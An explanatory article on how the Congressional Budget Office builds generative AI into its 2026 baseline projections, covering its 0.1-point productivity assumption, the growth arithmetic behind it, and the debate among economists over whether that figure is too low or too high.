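# How the Congressional Budget Office treats artificial intelligence in its baseline projections

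## How CBO builds a baseline, and what it said about AI before 2026

The Congressional Budget Office (CBO) is a nonpartisan agency that supplies the US Congress with economic and budget analysis. Congress created it in the Congressional Budget Act of 1974. Since 1975, it has produced projections, cost estimates for proposed laws, and reports on questions from Congress (Kling and Williams, 2026, *How Economists Can Help Inform Economic and Budget Analysis*). It makes no policy recommendations. Its best-known product is the baseline, a projection of the economy and of federal revenues, spending, deficits and debt for the current year and the next ten, assuming that tax and spending laws generally stay as they are. CBO also publishes an extended baseline that covers thirty years.

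Artificial intelligence affects these projections mainly through productivity. If AI lets the economy produce more from the same workers and machines, incomes and tax receipts rise, and debt is smaller relative to the economy. In February 2026 CBO began to include a small gain of this kind, 0.1 percentage point a year, from generative AI (software that produces text, images or computer code). CBO added this gain to projection methods that are decades old, and those methods largely explain the form the estimate took.

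### Who uses the baseline, and why it assumes current law

The House and Senate budget committees typically start from the baseline when they draft a budget resolution, the plan that sets overall levels of spending and revenue. CBO measures the cost of a bill against the baseline. Congress can also use the baseline to decide whether a bill falls under the rules that enforce budget limits, as CBO's *Testimony on the Congressional Budget Office's Baseline Projections and Cost Estimates* explains.

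All of these uses need a fixed point of comparison, and current law provides one. CBO argues that projections based on its own guesses about future legislation would be hard to interpret and less useful. If the baseline assumed that Congress would extend an expiring tax cut, for example, a bill to extend it would appear to cost nothing. So CBO takes the law as written, including scheduled changes. *CBO's Economic Forecast* (Betz 2025), a staff presentation on productivity, uses the example of the deduction for state and local taxes, which was limited to $40,000 in 2025 but falls to $10,000 after 2029. The forecast includes that drop and its economic effects, regardless of how likely Congress is to let it happen.

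The word "generally" in the definition covers some exceptions. Lawmakers modified the assumption of pure current law to give themselves a useful benchmark, according to *Separating "Current Law" from A "Do Nothing" Baseline*, an explainer from the Committee for a Responsible Federal Budget (CRFB). The clearest exception is discretionary spending, which Congress sets through appropriation acts. Congress has not yet provided most of the money for later years, but the rules require CBO to assume that funding grows with inflation. The law also requires CBO to project deficits without regard to the statutory limit on federal debt, according to CBO's ten-year outlook of January 2025, *The Budget and Economic Outlook*.

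CBO stresses that the baseline is not a prediction of budget outcomes, since Congress will almost certainly change the law. Because the baseline assumes current law, it excludes a future tax on AI companies, or a future program for workers who lose their jobs to AI, until Congress enacts it. But this rule applies only to legislation. CBO still has to take some view of AI's effect on output, even if that view is that no adjustment is needed.

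### From the economic forecast to the deficit

The economic forecast comes first. Its backbone is potential GDP, the most the economy can sustainably produce, adjusted for inflation. Betz lists the main ingredients:

- the potential labor force, meaning the number of people who would be working or looking for work if the economy ran at its sustainable level;
- the flow of services from the capital stock, which includes factories, equipment and software;
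- potential total factor productivity (TFP) in the nonfarm business sector, which makes up about three-quarters of the economy.

TFP is output per combined unit of labor and capital, and its growth is the part of output growth that more work and more capital do not explain. CBO combines the ingredients in a model of the kind that the economist Robert Solow introduced in the 1950s. In its textbook form:

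growth of output = growth of TFP + *a* × growth of capital services + (1 − *a*) × growth of labor

Here *a* is the share of income that goes to owners of capital, often put at about one-third. For example, if TFP grows by 1 percent a year, capital services by 2.4 percent and hours of work by 0.3 percent, output grows by 1 + 0.8 + 0.2, or 2 percent. Labor productivity, which is output per hour worked, grows by 1.7 percent. That is faster than TFP because each worker also has more capital. The distinction matters for AI because a new data center counts as capital, and only the output that exceeds the contribution of measured capital and labor shows up as TFP.

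CBO projects actual output with a separate model, which accounts for recessions, recoveries and other swings in demand. In later years, projected output depends mostly on potential output. In the January 2025 outlook, CBO projected that real GDP would grow by an average of 1.8 percent a year from 2027 through 2035. It attributed roughly four-fifths of that growth to the productivity of the labor force and the rest to a larger labor force. An error in projected productivity therefore directly affects the main source of projected growth.

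CBO then uses the economic forecast to project the budget. *How CBO Produces Its 10-Year Economic Forecast* (Arnold 2018) names GDP, inflation, interest rates and income as the variables that matter most for those projections. For example, projected wages and salaries drive projected receipts from the individual income tax. Inflation affects benefit payments and the prices that federal health programs pay, and interest rates determine the cost of the debt.

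The January 2025 outlook shows the size of these links by itemizing the changes since CBO's previous baseline in June 2024. CBO had raised its projection of total GDP for 2025 to 2034 by $7.2 trillion, or 2 percent. Largely as a result, economic revisions added $2.2 trillion to projected revenues, including $1.5 trillion in individual income taxes. Lower projected prices for prescription drugs helped reduce projected Medicare spending by $131 billion. Revised interest rates added $205 billion to interest costs, but smaller deficits reduced borrowing, which saved $398 billion. The new economic forecast cut projected ten-year deficits by $2.5 trillion in total, though changes in law and technical revisions offset more than half of that reduction.

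Growth also lowers the ratio of debt to GDP by raising GDP. The projection for debt held by the public (what the government owes to lenders outside its own accounts) in 2034 fell from 122 percent of GDP to 117 percent, partly because projected debt was smaller and partly because projected GDP was 2.3 percent larger. The increase in GDP came mainly from revised data on the size of the economy in 2024, and faster productivity growth contributed little. A productivity gain would affect the budget in many of the same ways, but its effects would build up year by year.

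### How the past sets projected productivity

Nobody can observe TFP directly, and there is no good theory of when the next useful invention will arrive, so CBO relies mainly on past data. Betz reported that, as of July 2025, CBO based its forecast of long-run TFP growth on a weighted average of growth over the past 25 years. CBO then adds the effects of policies or economic changes that "deviate significantly" from those of that period.

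The presentation includes several such layers, most of them due to legislation or immigration. CBO estimates that an extra dollar of public infrastructure raises potential GDP by 12.4 cents a year, and its models record that gain as productivity. An extra $500 billion of federal infrastructure spending would raise real GDP in 2034 by 0.12 percent if cuts elsewhere paid for it, and by 0.05 percent if the government borrowed the money. Workers who arrived in the immigration surge of the early 2020s were on average younger and less educated than the existing workforce, which holds TFP down for about five years, but the surge also added scientists and engineers, which slowly raises it. CBO made similar adjustments for the tax and spending bill that the House passed in May 2025, adjusting upward for research incentives and spectrum auctions and downward for limits on immigration and changes to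 student aid.

CBO estimated these effects even though most are small. It does not make a separate entry for every important technology because the average already reflects technological progress. Broadband, smartphones and cloud computing all spread during the 25-year window, so the average includes whatever they added to TFP. Projecting that average forward assumes that unspecified later inventions will matter about as much as those did. A separate entry for a later invention of similar importance would count its contribution twice.

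CBO needs to add to its projection only the part of AI's contribution that exceeds what the trend already includes. Suppose, with invented numbers, that past waves of information technology contributed 0.3 percentage point to average TFP growth, and that CBO expected AI to contribute 0.4 point while the older technologies faded. The right adjustment would be 0.1 point. A small adjustment is therefore compatible with a fairly large estimate of AI's total contribution, and anyone comparing CBO's figure with an outside estimate has to check whether that estimate measures the total or only the excess over the trend.

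The weakness of this method is that a long average is slow to reflect a sudden change. If a new technology raised TFP growth by half a percentage point from one year to the next, a simple 25-year average would rise by only a tenth of a point after five years. CBO's average is weighted, so the exact pace would differ, but this lag is why CBO also applies judgment.

In making that judgment, CBO aims for estimates "in the middle of the distribution of possible outcomes" and undertakes to explain the uncertainty around them. That phrase is clear enough for most economic variables, but for AI it matters whether "the middle" means the median or the probability-weighted average, and CBO's wording does not settle which. If AI had a 90 percent chance of adding 0.1 percentage point to annual growth and a 10 percent chance of adding 3 points, the median outcome would be 0.1 point but the weighted average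 would be about 0.4. CBO does weight by probability in at least one other setting. When an agency proposes a regulation, CBO typically counts a portion of the effects, often 50 percent, to reflect the chance that the rule never takes effect. A median projection, by contrast, would barely reflect a transformative scenario (one in which AI raises growth or displaces labor far beyond what earlier technologies did) unless CBO thought it about as likely as not.

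### AI in CBO's work of 2024 and 2025

CBO published its first report on AI, *Artificial Intelligence and Its Potential Effects on the Economy* (2024), on December 20, 2024, at the request of the House Budget Committee. CBO wrote that AI could change how businesses and the federal government provide goods and services, which could affect economic growth, employment and wages, and the distribution of income. Those effects would in turn change federal revenues and spending. CBO found the direction, size, and timing of the budget effects uncertain.

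Faster growth usually helps the budget, but the direction of AI's effect is uncertain, partly because of employment. People out of work pay less tax and draw more benefits. BABL AI's *AI Adoption May Reshape U.S. Economy and Federal Budget, CBO Report Finds*, a trade summary, describes the study's findings on jobs as ambiguous: generative AI had helped less experienced customer-service workers resolve problems faster, but automation could displace other workers.

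The distribution of income matters because the government taxes different kinds of income differently. In CBO's January 2025 figures for the mid-2030s, payroll taxes take roughly 13 or 14 cents per dollar of wages and salaries, and individual income tax comes on top. The corporate income tax takes about 13 cents per dollar of domestic corporate profits, although shareholders owe further tax on dividends and gains. If AI shifted income from wages to profits, revenue could grow more slowly than the economy. The government's own use of AI could also affect the budget. When the House Budget Committee (2024) announced the study, it highlighted the study's remarks on tax auditing and its comparison of AI to the steam engine and electrification. The committee also noted that the analysis was qualitative. The study described ways AI could affect the budget but gave forecasters no numbers to use in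 a projection.

CBO published its ten-year outlook four weeks later. The text does not mention AI, even in the account of growth, the list of revisions since June 2024 or the notes on potential GDP. The economic forecast reflected information only up to December 4, 2024, before the AI study appeared, which would have left little opportunity to include AI. The omission and the timing are good evidence that CBO made no separate adjustment for AI, but they are not proof, because a forecaster can adjust a productivity figure slightly without announcing it. This edition was also abbreviated, and CBO published *Additional Information About the Economic Outlook* (2025) on January 30 to fill in details of the same forecast.

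CBO's *The Long-Term Budget Outlook* (2025), published in March, extended the January projections to 2055, so the same evidence about AI applies to its first ten years. For the later decades, the evidence is the projected path of growth. The Peterson Foundation's *Long Term Budget Outlook Leaves No Room for Costly Legislation* reports that real GDP growth slows from 1.8 percent in 2026 to 1.4 percent at the end of the period. Debt reaches 156 percent of GDP. CBO later tested that figure in *The Long-Term Budget Outlook Under Alternative Scenarios* (2025), which includes scenarios with different productivity growth. Growth of 1.4 percent is hard to reconcile with a large AI boom, but it could easily include an AI gain of a tenth of a percentage point.

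The July presentation is more informative because it covers the method behind both outlooks. In it, Betz described long-run TFP growth as the 25-year average plus specific departures, none of which was AI. The documents disclose no AI adjustment in either outlook, and probably neither had one. Both outlooks still reflected AI indirectly, because the data CBO used to estimate its trend included any effect AI had on productivity by 2024.

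By then CBO was revising the method, developing ways to align the effects of recent policies "and other factors" more closely with its modeling of TFP, according to the same presentation. In September 2025, CBO's *Current View of the Economy From 2025 to 2028* still attributed most of the changes in the forecast to that year's tax and spending law, higher tariffs and lower immigration. On October 31, Betz and a colleague, Molly Shatto, presented on how to forecast TFP growth to the agency's panel of outside economic advisers, with Jonathan Haskel of Imperial College London as discussant (CBO 2025). The next ten-year outlook, in February 2026, included the AI assumption.

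## What the 2026 baseline assumes about AI

CBO named generative AI as a support to growth a month before it published an estimate of the effect. *CBO's Current View of the Economy From 2026 to 2028* (CBO 2026), a three-page update released in January 2026, projected real GDP growth of 2.2 percent in 2026 and 1.8 percent a year in 2027 and 2028. CBO expected the adoption of generative AI to help growth somewhat in the two later years by raising productivity. It also expected help in those years from the 2025 reconciliation act, a tax and spending law that would increase investment and the supply of labor.

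The update gives no figure for AI. CBO's explanation of what had changed since its September 2025 forecast covers the government shutdown, tariffs and immigration but not AI. This omission is consistent with a small assumption, since a gain of a tenth of a percentage point a year makes little difference by 2028. CBO finalized the forecast on December 3, 2025, and used the same cutoff for economic developments in its February outlook, so the AI assumption reflects what CBO knew by then.

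### From 0.1 percentage point to 1 percent of output

The full outlook followed on February 11. Its summary lists faster productivity growth from wider adoption of generative AI among the influences on growth after 2026 (CBO 2026). *How Might Fiscal Policy Respond to the Rise of Artificial Intelligence?* (Dynan, Elmendorf and Sheiner 2026) describes CBO's estimate, on page 38 of the full report, as an increase of 0.1 percentage point in annual total factor productivity growth in the nonfarm business sector over the coming decade. CBO estimated that output in 2036 would be 1 percent higher than without AI, according to *Trump's immigration curbs will help take 2.4 million people out of the workforce* (Bove 2026).

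Getting from 0.1 point to 1 percent takes two steps. The nonfarm business sector is about three-quarters of the economy, so the direct effect on GDP growth is smaller than the effect on the sector's TFP:

0.1 × 0.75 = 0.075 percentage point a year, or about 0.75 percent of GDP after ten years

The rest comes from investment. When TFP rises, each new machine or building earns more, so businesses buy more of them. In the textbook model from the previous section, capital eventually grows as fast as output. If *a* is capital's share of income and the amount of labor stays the same, the extra growth of output then satisfies

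extra output growth = direct effect + *a* × extra output growth

which means that the total effect is the direct effect divided by (1 − *a*). With a capital share of one-third, 0.075 point becomes about 0.11 point a year, or 1.1 percent after a decade. Capital takes time to build up, so the gain by 2036 should fall somewhere between 0.75 and 1.1 percent. CBO's figure of 1 percent is in that range. It also agrees with the calculations of Dynan and colleagues, who adapted CBO's own analysis of faster growth. They found that an extra 0.5 point of annual TFP growth would raise GDP by about 5 percent after ten years, and a fifth of that is 1 percent.

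Some press accounts applied the 0.1 point directly to GDP. Axios' *Deficits to stay high, fiscal trajectory "not sustainable"* (2026) describes it as additional growth per year, and the Reuters reporters Lawder and Cowan put the boost to GDP at about 10 basis points (hundredths of a percentage point) a year. This is close to right, but partly by luck, because two adjustments nearly cancel. The 0.1 point applies to only three-quarters of the economy, which lowers the effect on GDP, and the extra investment raises it again.

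The gain is large in dollars, at roughly $460 billion in 2036. That is one percent of a GDP of about $46 trillion, the level implied by CBO's projection of a $3.1 trillion deficit equal to 6.7 percent of GDP. But the gain is small compared with the uncertainty of the forecast. In *The Economic Outlook for 2026 to 2036 in 17 Slides* (2026), CBO estimates a two-thirds chance that nominal GDP growth will average between 2.7 and 5.1 percent a year from the end of 2024 to the end of 2036. That range spans 2.4 percentage points, more than twenty times AI's effect on annual growth.

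### CBO's reasons for a small number

CBO expects generative AI to improve "business efficiency and the organization of work" (quoted in Quartz, *Trump's tariffs amount to self-inflicted blows that will drag down the economy*). It expects the effects to be gradual because businesses typically take years to work such technologies into their processes. For example, a company that buys an AI system to handle invoices may still need to reorganize its accounting department before the system saves much labor.

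CBO attributes the gain to wide adoption of generative AI applications "currently in production," meaning products that already existed when it made the forecast. On a literal reading, the 0.1 point covers the spread of tools available in late 2025 and includes little or nothing for more capable systems that might follow. CBO may have allowed for some improvement when it chose the number, but its stated reason does not depend on any.

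CBO listed growth from AI among the key uncertainties in its forecast, Bove reports. According to Quartz, CBO raised two possibilities. AI could speed up the development of new products and create new tasks for workers, which would raise growth. Or it could bring improvements that only keep innovation at the pace of the past two decades. Under CBO's method, the second outcome would not justify an adjustment, because the trend already includes it.

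These reasons support a gain that arrives slowly. They don't establish whether it should be 0.1 point or something like 0.3. Slow adoption explains why little would happen in 2027, but by 2036 businesses will have had ten years to adjust. The exact size depends on CBO's judgment of how much existing applications can do once most businesses use them, and how much of that the trend already includes.

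### Data centers and a smaller workforce

AI also affects the forecast through investment. CBO projected that business investment would grow by 3.9 percent in 2026, which Bove attributes largely to data centers, high-end computers and the intellectual property needed to run AI at scale. This spending counts as capital, not TFP. Most of it is probably separate from the 1 percent gain in 2036, which comes from higher TFP and the investment that normally follows.

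*US Economic Growth Jumps on Massive AI Investment* (Rainey 2026) reports that private nonresidential investment grew at an annual rate of 12.7 percent in the third quarter of 2026, and investment in computers and related equipment at 37.4 percent, according to the first official estimate. Overall investment growth was more than three times what CBO had projected for the year, though a single quarter can't be compared directly with an annual forecast. Some of the spending went abroad, as imports of computer chips and other AI-related goods also surged, and imported equipment adds nothing to GDP when it is bought. In its slides, CBO projects that investment growth will slow through 2029 and pick up again from 2030, staying above the growth of potential GDP throughout.

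The AI assumption does not show up in the headline growth rate. CBO projects that real GDP will grow by an average of 1.8 percent a year from 2027 to 2036. Its January 2025 projection, which had no visible AI assumption, gave the same average for 2027 to 2035. CBO says growth in the later years is generally unchanged because some revisions raised it and others lowered it.

The main drag is slow growth of the labor force. The share of adults who work or look for work falls from 62.5 percent in 2025 to 61.9 percent in 2036, which CBO attributes to the changing makeup of the population. Lower immigration also reduces the number of workers. Bove reports that CBO now projects 2.4 million fewer people in the workforce by 2035 than it did a year earlier. That is roughly 1.4 percent of the US labor force of about 170 million. Because labor has a weight of about two-thirds in the growth equation,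 the direct loss of output is a little under 1 percent. By this rough calculation, the smaller workforce cancels most or all of what AI adds by 2036.

The American Enterprise Institute (AEI), a Washington think tank, also discusses the AI boost alongside lower immigration, and contrasts CBO's forecast of 1.8 percent growth with the 3.0 percent the Trump administration expected. CBO expects productivity growth to slow despite AI. Potential GDP grows by 2.1 percent a year from 2026 to 2030 but by 1.8 percent a year from 2031 to 2036, because output per member of the potential labor force grows more slowly after 2030.

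The assumption also matters for interest rates. Lawder and Cowan note that such a small gain undercuts a central argument in the administration's case for lower rates, which relied on AI raising productivity. Under that argument, if the economy can produce more without straining its capacity, the Federal Reserve has less inflation to fight. In CBO's long-run projections, however, faster productivity growth raises interest rates, because investment becomes more rewarding and businesses want to borrow more. Dynan and colleagues find that rates in CBO's analysis rise by roughly as much as TFP growth does. An AI gain of 0.1 point would then raise rates by about 0.1 point, offsetting part of the benefit to the budget.

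### What the baseline leaves out

CBO's extended baseline runs to 2056, but Dynan and colleagues point out that the agency has not published a figure for AI's effect after 2036. They report that TFP growth in the nonfarm business sector averages 1.1 percent a year over the thirty years, but how much of that growth CBO attributes to AI is unclear. AI's share matters more as time passes. Their results for a half-point gain, scaled down, imply that an extra 0.1 point a year for thirty years would raise output by about 3 percent in 2056. If the extra growth ended in 2036, the gain would stay a little above 1 percent.

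There is also no sign that the baseline includes job losses caused by AI. Quartz looked in the report for the widely predicted loss of white-collar jobs and did not find it. CBO's unemployment rate peaks at 4.6 percent in 2026 and falls to 4.2 percent by 2032, which CBO considers normal when the economy is neither overheated nor weak. Lasting displacement would raise that normal rate or reduce labor force participation by more than demographics could explain. To study displacement, Dynan and colleagues added it to CBO's projections themselves. In their most severe scenario, the unemployment rate ends up 2 percentage points higher and the participation rate 4 points lower.

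That scenario also gives all of the additional income to owners of capital, again as an addition to the baseline. A shift from wages to profits would also change tax revenue. When CBO explains the path of revenues in its summary, it cites individual income taxes, payments from the Federal Reserve and customs duties, but not such a shift. CBO might leave a minor effect out of a summary, so this is weaker evidence than the unemployment path, but the summary gives no reason to think that CBO built in a large shift.

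AI might also change the cost of federal programs. It might make medical care cheaper, or it might raise spending by leading to more diagnoses and treatment. *Answers to Questions for the Record* (2026), CBO's written replies to two senators, describes how the agency projects one large part of these costs. Senator Chuck Grassley had asked why CBO expected Medicare's hospital trust fund to last longer than the program's trustees expected. The main reason was that CBO projected spending per beneficiary on Part A, which pays for hospital stays and related care, to grow by 3.5 percent a year from 2024 to 2034, while the trustees projected 5.1 percent. CBO said that its estimates reflected current law, its latest demographic projections and the latest claims data, but it did not mention AI.

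Claims data will show any effect of AI on hospital costs only after it has happened, and the effect may be hard to pick out. Growth in Part A spending per beneficiary fell from 4.5 percent a year in the 2000s to 0.6 percent a year in the 2010s, a change far larger than any CBO expects from AI. The baseline does include one indirect effect of AI on spending. If AI raises wages, it also raises Social Security benefits for new retirees, since the benefit formula follows wages.

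### What Swagel has said

When the outlook came out, CBO director Phillip Swagel had concerns other than AI. He told Quartz in February that the policy environment still made forecasting difficult and that tariffs were an important source of volatility. In March he testified on the outlook before a Senate subcommittee, and the written questions that followed covered subjects such as spending, Medicare and tariffs.

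Swagel discussed AI with Neel Kashkari, president of the Federal Reserve Bank of Minneapolis, on October 8, 2026, at the bank's *2026 Institute Research Conference*. Kashkari asked whether AI could supercharge economic growth. According to *It's 'probably not plausible' that a strong economy can steady U.S. debt* (Ma, 2026), Swagel replied that CBO had detected an increase in TFP. He said that the forecasts due in early 2027 would incorporate CBO's views on AI and that future growth would be stronger, but not enough to stabilize the debt.

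CBO's February outlook already accounted for AI, so the remark about incorporating AI most likely means that CBO will update its assumption. Ma paraphrases this part of the conversation, and Swagel's exact wording may have been clearer. CBO does not appear to have changed the assumption between February and October. Dynan and colleagues still used the 0.1 point in July, and in October Ma still gave February's projection of debt, 120 percent of GDP in 2036, as CBO's view.

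CBO could forecast stronger growth next time without assuming a larger effect from AI, because a few years of strong productivity data raise its TFP trend whatever the cause. *Artificial Intelligence and the U.S. Economy* (Carollo, Crane and colleagues, 2026), by economists at the Federal Reserve Board, finds that AI's effect on aggregate productivity growth appears small so far and that the recent pickup probably reflects developments that came before generative AI spread. If that is right, CBO could raise its trend and keep its AI assumption at 0.1 point. If AI did cause part of the pickup, CBO would have to avoid counting that part in both the trend and the AI assumption.

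## Whether the AI assumption is too low or too high

Douglas Elmendorf, who directed CBO from 2009 to 2015, thinks the agency's AI assumption is too small. He told the news service The Center Square that in his own forecast he "would put in a bigger boost" than 0.1 percentage point a year. Philip Luck, who directs the economics program at the Center for Strategic and International Studies (CSIS), a Washington think tank, worries that the assumption is too large. In CSIS's *America’s Unproven Productivity Boom, and the Cost of Misreading the Data*, he writes that forecasters, including CBO, have begun to count on gains that the productivity data do not yet support.

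Both of them name CBO. Most other people in this debate forecast faster or slower growth without mentioning it, and their figures often measure something different from CBO's. Elmendorf gave no number of his own and said of the right one, "I don't think anybody can know."

### The case for a larger number

The most prominent forecast of faster growth comes from the Trump administration. *The Year in Review and the Years Ahead*, a chapter of the 2026 Economic Report of the President, projects that real GDP will grow by an average of 3.0 percent a year through 2036, compared with CBO's 1.8 percent. It projects that output per hour in the nonfarm business sector will grow by 2.9 percent a year, up from an average of 2.1 percent between 1953 and 2019. The administration credits deregulation, tax cuts that encourage investment, and the growing use of AI, but it gives no separate figure for AI.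 It used data through November 4, 2025, a month before CBO's cutoff, so newer information cannot explain its higher forecast.

*Productivity and Politics*, a commentary from the think tank American Action Forum, contrasts the administration's 2.9 percent figure for productivity growth with CBO's 1.4 percent. That overstates the gap somewhat, because CBO's figure appears to cover the whole economy. The national accounts assume that productivity does not grow in government and households, and the administration subtracts half a point largely for this reason, which makes its whole-economy figure about 2.4 percent. The remaining gap is one percentage point, ten times CBO's AI assumption.

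The administration notes that productivity grew this fast from 1948 to 1963. The American Action Forum replies that since 1948, growth of 3 percent or more has never lasted longer than 12 months. This is a strict standard, since one weak spell ends a streak even when the average stays high. But none of the later periods the administration lists reached 2.9 percent.

Administration officials have also attacked CBO's growth forecasts, but over the 2025 tax bill rather than AI. Fox Business' *White House pushes back on 'remarkably low' GDP forecasts* reports their argument that CBO underestimated how much the bill would raise growth.

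A better argument for a larger number is that CBO attributes the gain to applications already in production in late 2025, and AI has kept improving since then. Carollo and colleagues, the Federal Reserve Board economists, report that cost and capability have improved steadily, and at an accelerating rate by some measures. They cite an estimate that better algorithms make models three times as efficient each year, and measurements by METR, an organization that evaluates AI models, showing that new models can complete increasingly long software tasks. If businesses spend most of the next decade using much better tools than the ones CBO considered, 0.1 point will probably be too low.

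AI can also speed up research. Carollo and colleagues give several examples, including the recent "apparent resolution" of the Navier-Stokes problem, a famous question in mathematics, and the use of AI coding tools in AI research itself. Faster research could raise growth for as long as the discoveries keep coming, whereas a tool that makes paperwork cheaper raises output once, as it spreads.

Some writers consider more transformative scenarios. Philip Trammell and Anton Korinek reviewed models in which AI automates both production and research. In these models, higher output funds more machines, which produce more ideas, so growth keeps accelerating. Leopold Aschenbrenner has suggested that growth could reach 30 percent a year or more by the end of the decade, a forecast that *The economic alignment problem of artificial intelligence* (2026) includes among its scenarios. Ege Erdil and Tamay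 Besiroglu are more cautious. They give explosive growth roughly even odds by 2100 if AI can broadly substitute for human labor, according to *Forecasting the Economic Effects of AI* (Karger, Kuusela and colleagues, 2026). That estimate doesn't specify how much of the chance falls before CBO's baseline ends in 2036.

### What other forecasters expect

Karger and colleagues surveyed 69 economists, 52 AI experts, 38 forecasters with strong track records and 401 members of the public between October 2025 and February 2026. Respondents forecast economic growth, first overall and then under three scenarios for AI's abilities in 2030. In the slow scenario, AI can handle half of the freelance programming jobs that take an experienced person a day. In the rapid scenario, it surpasses people at most cognitive and physical tasks. On average, the economists gave the rapid scenario a 14 percent chance.

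The median economist and the median AI expert both expected real GDP to grow by 2.5 percent a year in the second half of the 2020s, faster than CBO and most other institutions expect. If progress is rapid, the economists expect growth of 3.3 percent in that period and 3.5 percent in the late 2040s. The administration's 3 percent is therefore close to what these economists expect in a scenario they consider unlikely.

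Part of the gap between 2.5 percent and CBO's forecast may come from different views about immigration or taxes. A comparison within the survey isolates AI better. Morningstar's *AI Isn’t the Boom, or the Bust, Many Expect* reports that the median economist predicts growth of 2 percent if AI progress is slow. The economists therefore seem to expect the chance of faster progress to add roughly half a point to annual growth. CBO's assumption adds only about a tenth of a point to GDP growth.

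Only about 3 percent of the experts the researchers contacted completed the survey, which took eight hours on average. People with a strong interest in AI were probably more likely to finish. But the answers predate most of the progress of 2026, which might have led respondents to give higher odds of rapid progress.

Economists who build their estimates from individual work tasks reach very different totals. MIT Stone Center's *Forecasting the Impacts of AI on Productivity* compares two well-known papers from 2024, one by Daron Acemoglu and one by Philippe Aghion and Simon Bunel, that use the same formula with different inputs. In simplified form:

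gain in TFP = share of the economy's tasks that AI improves × average cost saving on those tasks

With hypothetical inputs, a 5 percent share and a 15 percent saving give a gain of 0.75 percent over a decade, or less than 0.1 point a year, while a 20 percent share and a 30 percent saving give 6 percent, or about 0.6 point a year. Acemoglu's estimate is around 0.07 point a year, and Karger and colleagues report a range of 0.5 to 1.3 points from Aghion and Bunel. They also cite the Penn Wharton Budget Model, which projects that AI will raise GDP by 1.5 percent by 2035, somewhat more than CBO's 1 percent by 2036.

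CBO's number is near the low end of these estimates. For the whole economy it amounts to about 0.075 point, almost the same as Acemoglu's. But Acemoglu estimated AI's whole contribution, while CBO added only the part it thought the historical trend left out, so CBO's view of AI is probably more optimistic than Acemoglu's.

### The case that forecasters have moved too early

US labor productivity grew by about 1.3 percent a year from 2013 to 2019 and has grown by 2.4 percent a year since 2022. Some economists see the faster growth as an early gain from new technology. Luck thinks labor hoarding is the more likely cause. In 2020 and 2021, firms kept more workers than they needed because they expected demand to recover. As this surplus later shrank, output per hour rose without any new technology, but this kind of gain stops once the surplus is gone.

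Luck tests this explanation in three ways, beginning with growth accounting. Through 2025, labor input grew about 1.3 percentage points a year more slowly than it did from 2013 to 2019, while output growth barely changed. Labor-saving technology could also produce this pattern, but Luck argues that it would normally take heavy investment, and capital input growth also fell. He also cites a measure of TFP from the Federal Reserve Bank of San Francisco that removes the effect of working people and equipment harder. It rose by 0.07 percent in the year to the first quarter of 2026, while labor productivity rose by about 2.5 percent.

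Luck then compares the pickup with earlier ones. During the internet boom of 1995 to 2000, output grew by about 5 percent a year, well above its norm of 3 percent. After the 2001 recession and the financial crisis, productivity rose mainly because firms cut labor faster than output fell or recovered. Luck finds that the recent figures look more like 2009 than the 1990s. He also rejects a comparison with the early years of the personal computer, from 1987 to 1995, because hours worked were still rising then.

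His last test compares industries. If AI caused the pickup, the industries most exposed to AI should show the largest gains. Luck tried six measures of exposure, including one based on about two million conversations with Anthropic's Claude. None predicted which industries had the sharpest slowdown in hours after 2022, or which had faster productivity growth through 2024, the latest year with detailed data. The number of surplus workers an industry had kept did predict the slowdown in hours, even when Luck controlled for AI exposure.

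The industry test is his best evidence for hoarding, but other researchers have found some evidence of AI's effects in similar data. In *A New U.S. Productivity Chapter?*, Çakır Melek and Miller (2026) found faster productivity growth in industries that had adopted more AI, although adoption explained little of the aggregate change. In *Early Estimates of the Impact of AI Within BEA’s Industry Economic Accounts*, Highfill and Samuels (2026) of the Bureau of Economic Analysis found that AI raises productivity in their main model, but the result was less robust when they changed the timing. AI may well have helped some industries without yet having much effect on the whole economy.

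Carollo and colleagues reach a similar conclusion about the aggregate. They published their paper on November 12, 2026, but finished most of the analysis in June, so it largely misses the second half of the year. They also think AI will likely have large and persistent effects on productivity eventually. Their paper is evidence that a boom has not yet begun, but it gives no reason to expect a small effect by 2036.

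Luck's findings do not refute an AI assumption of 0.1 point either. He is explaining a pickup of 1.1 points a year, which is eleven times as large. CBO also expects the AI gain to arrive gradually from 2026 on, so industry data that end in 2024 could not show it. The $2.2 trillion of extra borrowing he warns of assumes that the whole labor-driven part of the pickup disappears, which would be a much bigger error than getting only the AI assumption wrong.

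His argument applies more strongly to CBO's underlying trend. Swagel said in October that CBO had detected an increase in TFP. If hoarding explains that increase and CBO responds to the increase by raising its trend in early 2027, the new baseline will project a temporary gain ten years forward.

### What current data can reveal about the next ten years

Weak data today are compatible with large gains later. When a technology such as electricity arrives, firms spend time and money redesigning work, training people and developing software. ICLE (2026), a law and economics research center, explains that this effort often slows measured productivity growth at first and speeds it up later, a pattern economists call the productivity J-curve. Pethokoukis (2026), in *What the Federal Reserve Is Saying*, finds the Fed economists' conclusion unsurprising and expects AI's effect to come later. But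 a disappointing technology would produce the same weak data in its early years.

Some newer productivity figures are stronger. The St. Louis Fed's *Early signs of AI-driven productivity growth in the information sector* (2026) reports that information-sector labor productivity has grown much faster than usual since generative AI appeared, and much faster than in the economy as a whole. In *What is the impact of AI on productivity?*, Imas sees signs of AI gains in the aggregate data too, after a large upward revision in early 2026. But the information sector had only 1.8 percent of US payroll jobs in 2025, according to the White House, and it was losing jobs. Some of its productivity gain could come from the adjustment Luck describes.

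How fast firms adopt AI matters more for 2036. Fortune (2026) reported in July that technologies typically take 20 to 30 years to spread across regions, occupations and firms, and that a lag of three to five years would be a huge change. If AI takes 20 to 30 years from ChatGPT's release in late 2022, it would finish spreading between 2042 and 2052, well after CBO's ten-year window. Carollo and colleagues find that adoption is growing rapidly, though most firms use AI lightly or not at all. *AI, Productivity, and Work*, a survey of US executives, also finds that use is widespread but light, and that measured gains lag behind those executives perceive.

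Better models do not automatically shorten the lag. Karger and colleagues found that experts' long-run forecasts differ mainly because they disagree about what highly capable AI would do to the economy, and less because they disagree about how soon it will arrive. Evidence that AI progress is speeding up is a good reason to expect more capable tools by 2036, but someone skeptical about adoption can accept that evidence and still forecast modest growth.

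Even a forecaster who expects fast adoption has to decide how much growth there would be without AI. In an essay for EIG (2026), the economist Chad Syverson notes that labor productivity grew by about 1.5 percent a year in the 2010s, roughly half its rate from 1995 to 2004. CBO's 25-year average covers the end of that boom and the slow years that followed. Whether 0.1 point looks low depends on whether other innovation could sustain that average without AI.

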